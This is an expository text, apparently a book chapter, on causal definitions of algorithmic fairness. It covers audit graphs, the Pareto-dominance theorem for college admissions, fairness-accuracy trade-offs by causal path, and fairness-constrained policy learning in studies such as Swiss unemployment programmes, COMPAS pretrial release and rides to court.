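In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) propose a document called a Causal Card. It records the graph, its main assumptions and omissions, whether the finding holds under other graphs, and what action the evidence can justify. When three discovery procedures disagreed about paths in the census data, they treated the disagreement as a finding. They also warn that someone summarising the audit can easily turn "no causal path in this graph" into "no causal effect".

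For the employment agency, an auditor could report:

- **Facts that need no graph:** 80% of citizens and 40% of foreigners would get places, and nationality isn't an input to the rule.
- **Verdicts that depend on the graph:** the rule is fair if the certificate leads to citizenship, and unfair if citizenship leads to the certificate.
- **Strength of a hidden cause:** one with a Γ of 3 could explain the whole association between nationality and certificates.
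- **Evidence that would help:** when people became citizens, when they got their certificates and where they grew up.

Kareem and Çeliktaş want organisations to publish their graph before an audit, so they can't switch to a more convenient one after seeing the results. But an organisation could still choose a convenient graph in advance. In the researchers' simulation of a lender that discriminated directly against women, the correct graph showed that changing an applicant's sex along forbidden paths would change 43% of decisions. Leaving out the direct arrow from sex to the outcome reduced that figure to 1.2%, while adding an unnecessary arrow raised it only to 44.5%. An auditor should therefore also test graphs the organisation didn't choose, including any proposed by the people it turned down.

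## What causal fairness constraints cost

Even if an organisation has the right causal graph, a causal definition of fairness may rule out its most useful decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied five such definitions and found that imposing them can harm the group they are supposed to protect.

### A simulated college

Their example is an imaginary college with 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a racial group that the college wants to admit more of, the target group. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which in turn affect their preparation and their test scores. The college sees only race and the test score. It values admitting an applicant at

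E[Y(1) | X = x, A = a] + λa

Here X is the test score, A is 1 for the target group and 0 for everyone else, and Y(1) is 1 for applicants who would graduate if admitted. The constant λ is a bonus for diversity. The researchers set it to 1/4, so the college values a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating as much as another applicant with a 75% chance.

"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences" computes the most valuable admissions rule that satisfies each of five definitions: counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness, counterfactual equalized odds, counterfactual predictive parity and principal fairness. In every case, another rule with the same number of places would admit both more target-group students and more future graduates.

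The paper's equations allow a rough calculation of the largest loss. In this college, counterfactual fairness leaves only a lottery in which every applicant has a 50% chance. The lottery would admit about 16,700 target-group students, and about 31,000 of all admitted students would graduate. If the college instead admitted the top-scoring half of each group, it would admit as many target-group students, and about 38,000 of all admitted students would graduate. It could then give a few more places to the target group and have both more target-group students and more graduates than under the lottery.

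### Why a better rule almost always exists

The general theorem covers stakeholders who disagree about how much to value diversity but agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and how to rank applicants within each group. For these stakeholders, every efficient rule has one cut-off per group. If a rule admits a weaker member of a group ahead of a stronger one, swapping the two always improves the outcome without changing the group's number of places.

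Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every distribution of features and outcomes, any rule that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. This means that all the stakeholders they consider would prefer the same alternative rule. The result also covers counterfactual fairness, which is path-specific fairness with every path forbidden.

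Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the precise meaning of "almost every" with a test that has only three possible scores. The shares of applicants with each score add up to 1, so every possible distribution is a point in a triangle. The exceptions are like a line across the triangle, which a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting. Continuous scores require a more general notion of negligible size, called prevalence. Exceptions are still possible. For instance, if the two groups were identical in every respect, a single cut-off could be both efficient and fair.

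The proof for counterfactual equalized odds has three steps:

1. With two groups, an efficient rule has two cut-offs. Choosing one group's cut-off determines the other's, because the college must admit the same share of would-be graduates from each group. The number of places then fixes both, so at most one efficient rule can qualify.
2. That rule must also admit the same share of would-be non-graduates from each group, and no cut-off is left to adjust. Suppose the shares happen to be 30% in both. If slightly more of one group's non-graduates had scored just below the cut-off instead of just above it, the shares would be 29% and 30%, and the rule would fail.
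3. The same small change breaks the coincidence wherever it occurs, so such coincidences make up only a negligible set of distributions.

Principal fairness imposes even more conditions, one for each type of person. At the clinic described earlier, for example, the two cut-offs that equalised surgery rates among responders left unequal rates among other patients.

The proof depends on exact equality. Few people would object to admitting 29% of one group's non-graduates and 30% of another's, and an efficient rule might come that close to equality. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2018) say the criticism also applies in spirit to approximate constraints. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish how much is lost under an approximate constraint, which will differ from case to case.

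### How counterfactual fairness can force a lottery

Suppose applicants can have a low, medium or high score, and that a college gives its best chance of admission, 90%, to high scorers outside the target group. If these applicants had belonged to the target group, 50% of them would still have scored high, 30% would have scored medium and 20% low. Let d(s) be the chance of admission for a target-group applicant with score s. Counterfactual fairness requires

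0.5 · d(high) + 0.3 · d(medium) + 0.2 · d(low) = 0.9

None of the three chances can exceed 90%, the best chance the college gives anyone, so their average can equal 90% only if all three do. Every target-group applicant therefore has a 90% chance, whatever their score. A low scorer outside the target group might have had any of the three scores had they been in it, but each score carries a 90% chance there, so their actual chance must also be 90%. Everyone therefore has the same chance, which must be 50%, not 90%, because the college has places for only half of the applicants.

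The college may still use features that race doesn't affect. If it also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, it could select students by age but not by test score. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) similarly concludes that when all variables are discrete, almost no causal model allows a counterfactually fair function to depend on anything the protected attribute affects.

The averaging argument doesn't apply to the earlier example of a college that made counterfactually fair predictions from test scores. Changing A there shifts everyone's score by exactly 8 points, so each applicant has one counterfactual score instead of a spread of possible scores. The college could admit applicants with A = 0 who score at least 70 and applicants with A = 1 who score at least 62.

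Nilforoshan and colleagues mention constant shifts as an exception, but expect them to be rare because race probably affects scores in complicated ways. That is plausible, though Silva's example of two correlated potential scores showed that the same records can fit both a model in which everyone keeps their rank and one in which ranks partly reshuffle. The college can use test scores under the first model but must draw lots under the second.

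Some path-specific definitions are weaker because they require equal decisions only on average within broad categories of applicants, instead of for each combination of race and score. The lottery argument doesn't apply to these definitions, but the dominance theorem usually does.

Counterfactual predictive parity requires only that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. A college can sometimes meet this condition by adjusting its two cut-offs and remain efficient. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it can't if the target group has lower average chances of graduating and each group's chances follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with the same concentration. If both groups faced the same cut-off on these chances, rejected target-group applicants would be less likely to graduate than other rejected applicants, so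 the college would have to raise the target group's cut-off to equalise the shares. It would then reject target-group applicants who had better chances than some of the people it admitted, and admitting them instead would increase both diversity and graduation.

### Better for whom?

The stakeholders in the theorem are people with views on how the college should choose students, such as members of its admissions committee, and do not include the applicants. When places are scarce, any change of rule means somebody loses a place, and a low-scoring applicant has a better chance under a lottery than under any cut-off above their score.

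Medical screening is a clearer case because there is no shortage of tests. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used survey data on 18,000 US adults to estimate the risk of diabetes, assuming that a test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. They examined simpler, non-causal constraints:

- If the model ignores race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a worthwhile test, and about 9% of White patients have a test that costs them more than it is worth.
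- If each group has the same screening rate, the cut-off is about 1% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients.
- If each group has the same rate of missed cases, the cut-offs are 0.9% and 2.5%.

Each of these constraints makes some patients in both groups worse off without freeing a scarce place for anyone else. The case against a fairness constraint is therefore much stronger here than at the college.

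The theorem also assumes that stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants within each group. Suppose two target-group applicants score 76 and 74, and the second went to a much worse school. If some committee members prefer the first applicant and others the second, swapping them no longer pleases everyone. The more the committee disagrees, the fewer rules are dominated. The theorem also assumes that stakeholders value each additional target-group student equally, which excludes anyone who wants more target-group students only until the class matches the applicant pool.

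A more serious problem is that the college's formula measures success only by Y(1), whether an applicant would graduate if admitted. It leaves out Y(0), whether the applicant would graduate from some other college if rejected. In the simulation, an applicant with a 90% chance of graduating if admitted has an 85% chance if rejected. For an applicant with a 50% chance if admitted, the chance if rejected is 38%. The formula favors the first applicant, even though admission raises that applicant's chance of graduating by only 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the second.

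If the college instead ranked applicants by how much admission would help them, it would favour those with middling preparation. By a rough calculation from the paper's equations, it would then admit a larger share of the target group than of everyone else, even with no bonus for diversity. Much of the conflict between graduation and diversity in this example therefore comes from the choice of objective.

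The rule that beat the lottery above may be illegal, because it uses a lower test-score cut-off for one race. The theorem counts an alternative as feasible if it doesn't exceed the number of places, whether or not it is legal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note in a later revision of their paper that the US Supreme Court barred colleges in 2023 from explicitly considering race in admissions, although colleges may consider what applicants say about how race has affected their lives. A single score cut-off for everyone would comply. But by a rough calculation from the simulation's equations, it would admit only about 31% of the target group, compared with half under the lottery, so it doesn't beat the lottery on both counts.

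Finally, the theorem assumes that each applicant's chance of graduating is known. A college that underestimated the target group's chances could admit a worse class than it would under a cruder rule, and a simple requirement such as demographic parity might protect against such errors. The causal definitions protect against them less well, because to apply them the college must estimate the same potential outcomes or a whole causal model.

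### Fairness as a limit on decisions

The theorem may not persuade people who defend fairness constraints. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, explain that duty-based moral theories can be understood as limits on which actions are allowed, whatever the consequences. Someone who thinks it wrong to reject an applicant because of race already expects that principle to make some outcomes worse, so proof that it does is not in itself a reason to abandon the principle.

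Card and Smith also say that the usual difficulty with such theories is justifying the particular limits they set. This is especially difficult for the lottery. A ban on rejecting people because of race has an obvious rationale, but it is hard to see whom a college wrongs by considering test scores at all, especially if ignoring them leads to fewer graduates from every group. A defender could say that the scores reflect the effects of past discrimination. That is a good reason to correct the scores, but a weaker reason to discard all their information about preparation.

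Silva replies that counterfactual fairness applies to predictions, and that organisations can consider other aims when they turn predictions into decisions. A college could rank applicants by fair predictions and also set a minimum intake from some backgrounds. This gives the college more freedom, but the lottery argument still applies, because it also holds when d(s) is a predicted mark instead of a chance of admission. The college would still need something like a constant shift before its predictions could use test scores.

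Silva's other, more fundamental objection is that graduation rates and loan defaults partly reflect the prejudice and hardship people face, so a rule that optimises them takes an unfair world as given. Silva calls such outcomes "biased-by-construction". A college that tries to maximise the number of graduates will then prefer applicants who face fewer obstacles, and the diversity bonus only partly offsets this. Nilforoshan and colleagues could answer that their approach allows any objective, including one that gives more weight to students who overcome obstacles. But somebody has to choose the weights, and Card and Smith argue that any such measure of value is inherently contested and political.

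Officials who make the choice openly can at least see what they give up. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that spends $10,000 on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing. Half of the 10,000 people with hearings are Black, and they live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. If the city maximizes attendance, 730 people who would have missed their hearing get to court, and about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides lowers that number to 710, so officials can decide whether the even split is worth 20 more missed hearings.

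*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (Enouen, Sun and Liu, 2023) reuses the same simulated college and proposes a criterion, "no-worse-off", that conflicts less with efficiency. It compares each group's outcomes under the college's rule with what they would be if the college admitted nobody. In the simulation, about 59% of other applicants and 41% of the target group would graduate even if the college admitted nobody. Under the criterion, the college is responsible only for what its decisions add to that 18-point gap. Many efficient rules satisfy the criterion, but a college can satisfy it while doing nothing about the existing gap.

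### How much accuracy each path carries

An organisation may accept some causal paths and forbid others. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much blocking each of the three links in the standard graph increases prediction error. They train a neural network for each combination of blocked paths, requiring the attribute to have no average effect along those paths and its real effect along the others.

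The loss from blocking a path can depend on which paths are already blocked. If two paths carry similar information, blocking the first may cause little loss and blocking the second a lot. The researchers therefore average the loss from each path over all six orders of blocking the three paths, which gives the path's Shapley value.

In two of their data sets, they measure accuracy by AUROC. For reoffending, this is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person who reoffended higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, and it is 50% for a model that guesses at random.

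| Records | Blocked path | Loss of AUROC | Reduction in the gap between groups' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: reoffending, by race | Indirect, through criminal record | About 12% | 5% |
| | Spurious, through age and sex | 6% | 3% |
| | Direct | Negligible | Not stated |
| UCI Credit: payment default, by sex | Indirect, through education, work and finances | 5% | 1.5% |
| | Direct or spurious | Not clearly different from zero | Not clearly different from zero |

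The paper divides the reduction in the gap by the loss of accuracy to find which path, when blocked, narrows the gap most relative to the accuracy lost. For COMPAS, this is the spurious path, with a ratio of 0.50, slightly above the 0.42 for the indirect path. In the third data set, on the salaries of US government employees, blocking the indirect path reduces accuracy the most, and blocking the direct path gives the highest ratio.

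Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that, from a causal viewpoint, fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. Their credit data fit that conclusion only for the indirect path. Blocking a path that carries no effect doesn't reduce accuracy, but an organisation can't know which paths those are without measuring. Accuracy here also means accuracy in predicting what the records contain, so a drop in AUROC for COMPAS is partly a loss in predicting whom the police arrest.

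Blocking each path separately can reduce accuracy far more than requiring counterfactual fairness. The college's fair prediction of first-year marks was 59.2 + 0.5(T − 70 + 8A). Changing A from 0 to 1 adds 4 marks directly and takes off 4 through the test score, so the total effect is zero and the prediction is counterfactually fair. A linear prediction with no effect along either path can't use A or T, so it has to give everyone the same mark. If U has a standard deviation of 10, this increases the mean squared error by 27.56, compared with 2.56 for the counterfactually fair prediction. In Plecko and Bareinboim's linear example, the fully fair predictor likewise ignores the mediator. They also count the interaction between the two paths at half its true size, which understates the total loss when both effects run in the same direction.

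### Which criteria can hold together

A lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies all the fairness criteria in the table below, so the conflicts concern rules that select people for a reason. A lottery can still fail counterfactual predictive parity, which is not in the table. In the simulated college, about half of the target group and two-thirds of other applicants would graduate if admitted. Those rates would also hold among the applicants a lottery turned away.

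The first row follows Silva rather than Rosenblatt and Witter.

| Criteria | Can hold together when | Conflict when |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity | The rule uses only background terms that are independent of A and that the features reveal exactly | The rule uses a confounder that differs between groups, or changing A would alter people's ranks |
| Counterfactual fairness and treatment parity | The rule uses only features that A doesn't affect | The rule needs A to undo A's effect on other features |
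| Counterfactual fairness and blocking every path separately | A affects none of the features the rule uses | Effects along different paths cancel out |
| Counterfactual fairness and principal fairness | A affects no features, and the groups have the same features and mix of types | The rule relies on a feature that is more common in one group but unrelated to people's types |
| Principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds (the college's version, based on Y(1)) | Everyone would have the same outcome without the treatment, Y(0) | Outcomes without the treatment vary, and the groups differ in their mix of types |
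| Principal fairness and demographic parity | The groups have the same mix of types | The mix differs, and the rule favours some types |
| Principal fairness and benefit fairness | The features reveal who is a responder | The features don't reveal this, and the groups differ in how much they gain |
| Benefit fairness and demographic parity | The groups have the same distribution of benefits | The distributions differ, and places go to those who gain most |
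| Benefit fairness and the largest total benefit | One cut-off on τ(x) applies to everyone | The organisation also gives one group a bonus |
| Counterfactual equalized odds or principal fairness, and Pareto efficiency | The groups are alike | Almost every other case, if stakeholders agree on rankings within groups |

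## Learning allocation rules with fairness constraints

An organisation that has chosen a fairness criterion still has to find the best rule that meets it. Researchers usually do this in two stages, as in the Swiss unemployment study described earlier. They score every treatment for each person, then search a set of permitted rules for the one with the highest average score.

### Scoring and searching

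The simplest score is a prediction, μ_k(x), of the average outcome for people with features x under treatment k. A "doubly robust" score adds the correction from the child-welfare study described earlier, which applies only to people who actually had that treatment:

score = μ_k(x) + (Y − μ_k(x)) / e_k(x)

Here e_k(x) is the chance that someone with features x had treatment k. For people who did not have treatment k, the score is μ_k(x). Suppose a model predicts 15 months in work after a course, but the quarter of people who took it worked for 17 months. Their scores are 15 + 2/0.25 = 23 and everyone else's are 15. The average score is 17, which is correct even though the model's prediction was wrong. The assumptions are the same as in the child-welfare study.

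The permitted rules might be short decision trees, linear formulas or neural networks. In the Swiss study, Bearth and colleagues used trees with three levels of splits as the rules and plain predictions as the scores. They searched for the best tree as a whole, whereas ordinary decision trees are built one split at a time.

### Who gets treated and who benefits

Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, distinguish two places where a rule can be fair. "Action fairness" concerns who gets the treatment. It requires decisions to be independent of the protected attribute A, as demographic parity does, and the rule may not use A. "Value fairness" concerns the outcomes that follow. If d(x, a) is the chance that a rule treats someone, the average outcome in group a is

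V_a(d) = E[d(X, A) · Y(1) + (1 − d(X, A)) · Y(0) | A = a]

A value-fair rule either keeps the gap between V₀ and V₁ below a limit or, under max-min fairness, makes the smaller of the two as large as possible.

Suppose there are 100 places on a course and two groups of 100 people with the same job prospects. The course raises the chance of finding work by 10 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second.

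| Who gets the places | Average gain, first group | Average gain, second group | Extra people in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the first group | 10 points | 0 | 10 |
| Half of each group | 5 points | 2.5 points | 7.5 |
| A third of the first group and two-thirds of the second | 3.3 points | 3.3 points | 6.7 |

The second rule treats the groups at equal rates but leaves a gap in outcomes, which the third rule closes by treating them at different rates.

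### Where a constraint can enter

Let V(d) be the average outcome for everyone. Researchers have added fairness to the search in at least four ways:

- **Cleaned inputs:** maximise V(d), using only features that have been made independent of A.
- **A penalty:** maximise V(d) − λ|V₁(d) − V₀(d)|, where a larger λ gives more weight to equality.
- **Protection of the worst-off group:** maximise the smaller of V₀(d) and V₁(d).
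- **The least unfair efficient rule:** minimise a chosen measure of unfairness among rules that maximise αV₁(d) + (1 − α)V₀(d) for some α between 0 and 1.

In the course example, the penalty has no effect until λ reaches 1/6. Above that, the best rule jumps from the first row of the table to the third. The change would be more gradual if gains varied within each group.

Frauen and colleagues use two competing neural networks to remove information about the protected attribute A from the inputs. One network condenses a person's features while the other predicts A from the result, and training continues until the predictions are little better than chance. They can then add a fairness penalty or a max-min objective, which maximizes the average outcome of the worst-off group. The table shows average outcomes in a simulated lending problem with 3,000 people.

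| Rule | Everyone | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Cleaned inputs | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1.43 |
| Cleaned inputs and a penalty | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| Cleaned inputs and max-min | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Cleaning the inputs made the rule's decisions nearly independent of A, but it reduced the worse-off group's average outcome to almost zero. Max-min protection then reversed that loss by halving the other group's outcome. The paper describes the max-min rule as better for the worse-off group than no constraint, but it reports 0.73 for that group under the max-min rule and 0.74 with no constraint.

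The paper also proves that if places are unlimited and a rule may use A, max-min fairness need not change the rule. Each group can then have its own best rule without making the other worse off. In the course example, the groups compete for places, so max-min fairness does change the rule.

One test used data from an experiment that offered free health insurance to low-income adults in Oregon in 2008. The rule chose whom to insure to reduce medical costs, with sex as the protected attribute. Cleaning the inputs cut the correlation between sex and the rule's recommendations from 0.129 to 0.015. The average outcome fell from 0.137 to 0.130 on the paper's scale, and it fell for both men and women.

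Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, want to avoid constraints that harm everyone. In the course example, giving nobody a place would also equalise gains, so they consider only rules that are not Pareto dominated and pick the least unfair of those. They applied the method to a student entrepreneurship programme with at most 150 places and 335 finalists, 26% of them women. The outcome was whether a student worked in the start-up after the programme ended.

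| Rule | Women working in the start-up | Men working in the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Uses sex, largest total | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Ignores sex, largest total | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Ignores sex, and women must gain at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Uses sex, efficient, with the smallest gap in treatment rates | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The third rule is worse for both sexes than the first, which supports the paper's warning about constraints. However, men do slightly better under the second rule than under the first. The fourth rule makes treatment rates as equal as efficiency allows but leaves the largest gap in outcomes. The data include only about 87 women, so chance could explain much of the difference between these rules.

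### The Swiss unemployment programmes

Bearth and colleagues also clean the inputs, but they want caseworkers to be able to read the resulting rule. Sex and nationality, the protected attributes, divide the job-seekers into four groups. They adjust each feature X by

X̃ = F⁻¹(F(X | A))

F(X | A) is a person's rank within their own group, from 0 to 1, and F⁻¹ gives the value at that rank among all job-seekers. Suppose a Swiss man who earned 60,000 francs and a foreign woman who earned 35,000 are both at rank 0.4 in their groups. If a job-seeker at rank 0.4 overall earned 45,000, that becomes the adjusted earnings for both.

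Whether someone has a degree is a yes-or-no feature, so many people share the same rank. The method assigns them different ranks at random. If 40% of a group have no degree, they get random ranks between 0 and 0.4, and the others between 0.4 and 1.

A tree built on adjusted values is hard to explain to a job-seeker. The researchers therefore convert each cut-off back into an actual age, income or qualification, separately for each group, which turns one tree into four. If a cut-off falls among people with the same value, a lottery decides which branch each of them takes. With a cut-off at rank 0.5 in the group above, everyone without a degree takes one branch, along with a randomly chosen sixth of those with one.

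The final tree assigns most people under 31 to a computer course. Older people are assigned to a computer course if they earned more than a certain amount and to a vocational course otherwise. The age cut-offs are similar in all four groups, but the earnings and degree cut-offs differ a great deal, most of all between Swiss men and foreign women. The final rule therefore uses sex and nationality explicitly, even though the method first removes them from the inputs.

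Adjusting features one at a time doesn't make their combinations independent of A. Suppose half of each group is older and half has low earnings. If all the older people in one group have low earnings and none in the other do, a rule that selects older low earners takes half of the first group and nobody from the second.

The table shows expected months in work over the 31-month period, with Cramér's V again measuring the association between programme and group.

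| How people get a programme | Months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' choices | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Everyone takes a computer course | 17.87 | 0 |
| Each person's highest-scoring programme | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| The same, with scores adjusted by group | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Tree that uses sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that ignores them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree with adjusted features | 17.88 | 0.087 |
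| Tree with adjusted features and scores | 17.88 | 0.077 |

Adjusting both features and scores cuts the association by about 70% with no visible loss of employment. But even the best tree gains only about one day of employment over sending everyone to a computer course, so there was little to lose. None of these rules has a budget limit, and adding one could make fairness reduce employment more.

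Requiring a short tree seems to reduce days of work more than requiring fairness does. Giving each person their highest-scoring programme adds about nine days of work compared with the trees and is also more equal than either unadjusted tree. That advantage is probably overstated, because the same predictions are used to choose each person's programme and to measure the result.

The study better tests how much fairness reduces the gain from targeting when it counts only employment in months 20 to 31, after most people have finished their courses. The tree that ignores sex and nationality then gains 0.116 months over the best single programme, and the fully adjusted tree gains 0.104. Fairness therefore reduces the gain by about a tenth, while Cramér's V falls from 0.354 to 0.029. The paper reports that tests no longer detect dependence on group for this outcome. That is true of the adjusted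 tree before it is translated back into the original features, but tests still detect dependence in the translated tree at the usual 5% level.

An unchanged average can hide individual gains and losses. The researchers compared the fully adjusted tree with the one that ignores sex and nationality, and grouped people by how their predicted months in work differed between the two.

| Change | People | Average change in months | Women | Swiss | Average past earnings (francs) |
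|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss | 185 | −2.16 | 54% | 79% | 25,671 |
| Moderate loss | 392 | −1.00 | 58% | 59% | 27,756 |
| None on average | 10,688 | 0 | 43% | 64% | 43,965 |
| Moderate gain | 399 | +0.93 | 52% | 65% | 27,246 |
| Large gain | 196 | +1.97 | 58% | 73% | 28,049 |

Almost everyone who gained or lost belonged to a vulnerable part of the sample, with an average age of about 42 and low past earnings. Women made up about 57% of the losers and 54% of the gainers, and Swiss citizens made up 65% of the losers and 68% of the gainers. The new rule gave the groups more equal access to each programme, but it doesn't seem to have moved much employment from men to women or from Swiss citizens to foreigners.

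### School funding, pretrial release and rides to court

He and Guo (2020), in *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*, limit the gaps between groups in both outcomes and treatment rates. They use a causal tree to sort people into types with similar treatment effects, then choose the share of each group to treat within each type. They choose the shares that maximise the average outcome within limits on the number of treatments, the gap in average outcomes and the largest gap in treatment rates within any type. Setting the last limit to zero comes close to benefit fairness, since people of one type have the same estimated effect.

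In the paper's simulation, the protected group gains 40% more from treatment than the other group. With no limit on the gap in outcomes between the groups, treating everyone produces an average gain of 0.6. If the gap can't exceed 0.1, the paper's equations imply an average gain of only 0.30 with equal treatment rates, compared with 0.55 if the rates may differ. Because the protected group already gains more, narrowing the gap means treating more of the other group, although the paper credits the improvement to preferring the protected group.

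The paper's example of extra lessons for struggling pupils is hypothetical, and its real data cover about 2,000 US counties. The treatment is above-median school funding, the outcome is the average test score, and the protected attribute is whether a county has an above-median share of Black households. Requiring equal treatment rates made some limits on the score gap impossible to meet. Allowing different rates made smaller gaps possible and raised average scores, with more funding going to counties in Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and the Carolinas. The paper presents these results in curves and maps, not a table. They depend on the assumption that no unrecorded factor affects both funding and scores.

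Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, apply the fairness constraint before choosing a rule. They fit a formula for the treatment effect while keeping its average prediction nearly equal across groups, then treat everyone with a positive predicted effect. They acknowledge that equal averages don't guarantee equal treatment rates. If everyone in one group has a predicted effect of 2, while half of another group has −2 and the other half has 6, both averages are 2, but the rule treats all of the first group and only half of the second.

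In the paper's simulation, fully equalizing the averages reduced welfare by 0.13. This is roughly an eighth of the welfare from perfect targeting, which the simulation's equations imply is about 1.05. The paper also uses records of 2,013 white and 3,175 Black defendants from the COMPAS data to learn a rule for pretrial release. The fairness constraint cut the racial gap in decisions from 32 to 9 percentage points, but the estimated rearrest rate rose from 27% to 34%. The paper calls this a small impact, although it means that about a quarter more people would be rearrested. The objective counts only rearrests, so it ignores the harm that detention does to defendants.

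Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, put the decision-maker's preferences directly into the objective:

U(d) = E[value of the outcome] − Σ λ_a |average spending on group a − average spending on everyone|

The rule must also stay within a budget. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find such a rule quickly. The example uses 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. The office might pay for clients' rides to court. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With an $80,000 budget, buying the rides that prevent the most missed hearings per dollar would mean spending $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. This calculation assumes that everyone who gets a ride attends.

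Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then simulated learning a rule as clients arrived, with an average budget of $5 per client. They set λ to 0.004, so each dollar by which a group's spending differed from the average counted as much as four missed hearings per 1,000 clients. Under one learning method, the penalty reduced the shortfall in spending on Vietnamese clients from $3.36 to $2.21. Under two others, it reduced the shortfall from about $2.20 to $1.21 and from $2.38 to $1.29. Unlike a penalty on outcome gaps, this penalty did not increase the trial size that the researchers' theory requires, because an organisation knows what it would spend on each group without estimating outcomes.

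Choosing λ is a political decision. In the researchers' survey of 136 Americans, most were willing to accept more missed hearings to give Black residents of an imaginary city more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans preferred to give Black residents about half of the rides, but individual answers varied widely.

### Why the cost varies

The studies measure fairness and benefit in different units, so the table is useful only for comparing before and after within each row.

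| Study | Gap before and after | Average result before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bearth and colleagues, 31 months | Cramér's V: 0.266 → 0.077 | 17.88 → 17.88 months in work |
| Bearth and colleagues, months 20 to 31 | Cramér's V: 0.354 → 0.029 | 7.87 → 7.86 months in work |
| Frauen and colleagues, Oregon | Correlation: 0.129 → 0.015 | 0.137 → 0.130 |
| Frauen and colleagues, simulation | Difference in decisions: 2.42 → 0.23 | 1.24 → 1.01 |
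| Kim and Zubizarreta, COMPAS | 32 → 9 percentage points | 27% → 34% rearrested |

Fairness constraints reduce an allocation rule's benefits only slightly when the treatments work almost equally well for each person, as in the Swiss study's main results. The loss is much larger when some people gain a lot from a treatment, others gain nothing or are harmed, and group membership helps to tell them apart. A rule based on cleaned inputs must then treat both kinds of people alike.

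The loss in total benefit also depends on how much equality the organisation demands. The first people to be swapped are usually near the cut-off and gain similar amounts, while later swaps involve people who gain very different amounts. In the cancer clinic described earlier, narrowing the gap in surgery rates from 50 to 20 percentage points led to three more deaths, and closing the remaining 20 points led to about six more. In Kim and Zubizarreta's simulation, reducing unfairness likewise caused no noticeable loss at first, but the losses then grew rapidly.

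### When using the attribute openly helps everyone

Using the protected attribute can both increase the total benefit and narrow the gap if a feature means different things in different groups. Suppose two groups of 100 people compete for 100 course places, and past earnings are the only other feature.

| People | Past earnings | Gain from the course |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in the first group | 50,000 | 10 points |
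| 50 in the first group | 70,000 | 0 |
| 50 in the second group | 30,000 | 10 points |
| 50 in the second group | 50,000 | 0 |

A rule that uses group membership can treat the lower-earning half of each group, which puts 10 extra people in work. A rule that uses only earnings has to give all 100 people who earned 50,000 the same chance of treatment. The best such rule treats everyone who earned 30,000 and fills the remaining places by lottery among those who earned 50,000. On average, it treats 25% of the first group and 75% of the second, and puts only 7.5 extra people in work.

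This may be why the Swiss trees gave more equal results when they used sex and nationality and the researchers counted only later employment, in months 20 to 31. Using the two attributes lowered Cramér's V from 0.354 to 0.252 and slightly raised the months in work, from 7.872 to 7.878.

Over the full 31 months, using the attributes widened the gap instead. Using them openly can have this effect when group membership predicts who gains more, as in the first course example. If no other features were available there, a rule that used membership would give every place to the first group, while a rule that ignored it would have to assign places at random.

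Where the law forbids using the attribute in individual decisions, an organisation may still be able to use it while comparing possible rules. The third rule in the entrepreneurship study ignored each applicant's sex, but the search for it used sex to check that women gained at least as much as men. Compared with the other rule that ignored sex, it raised women's rate of start-up work from 28.8% to 33.1% and lowered men's from 28.5% to 26.5%.
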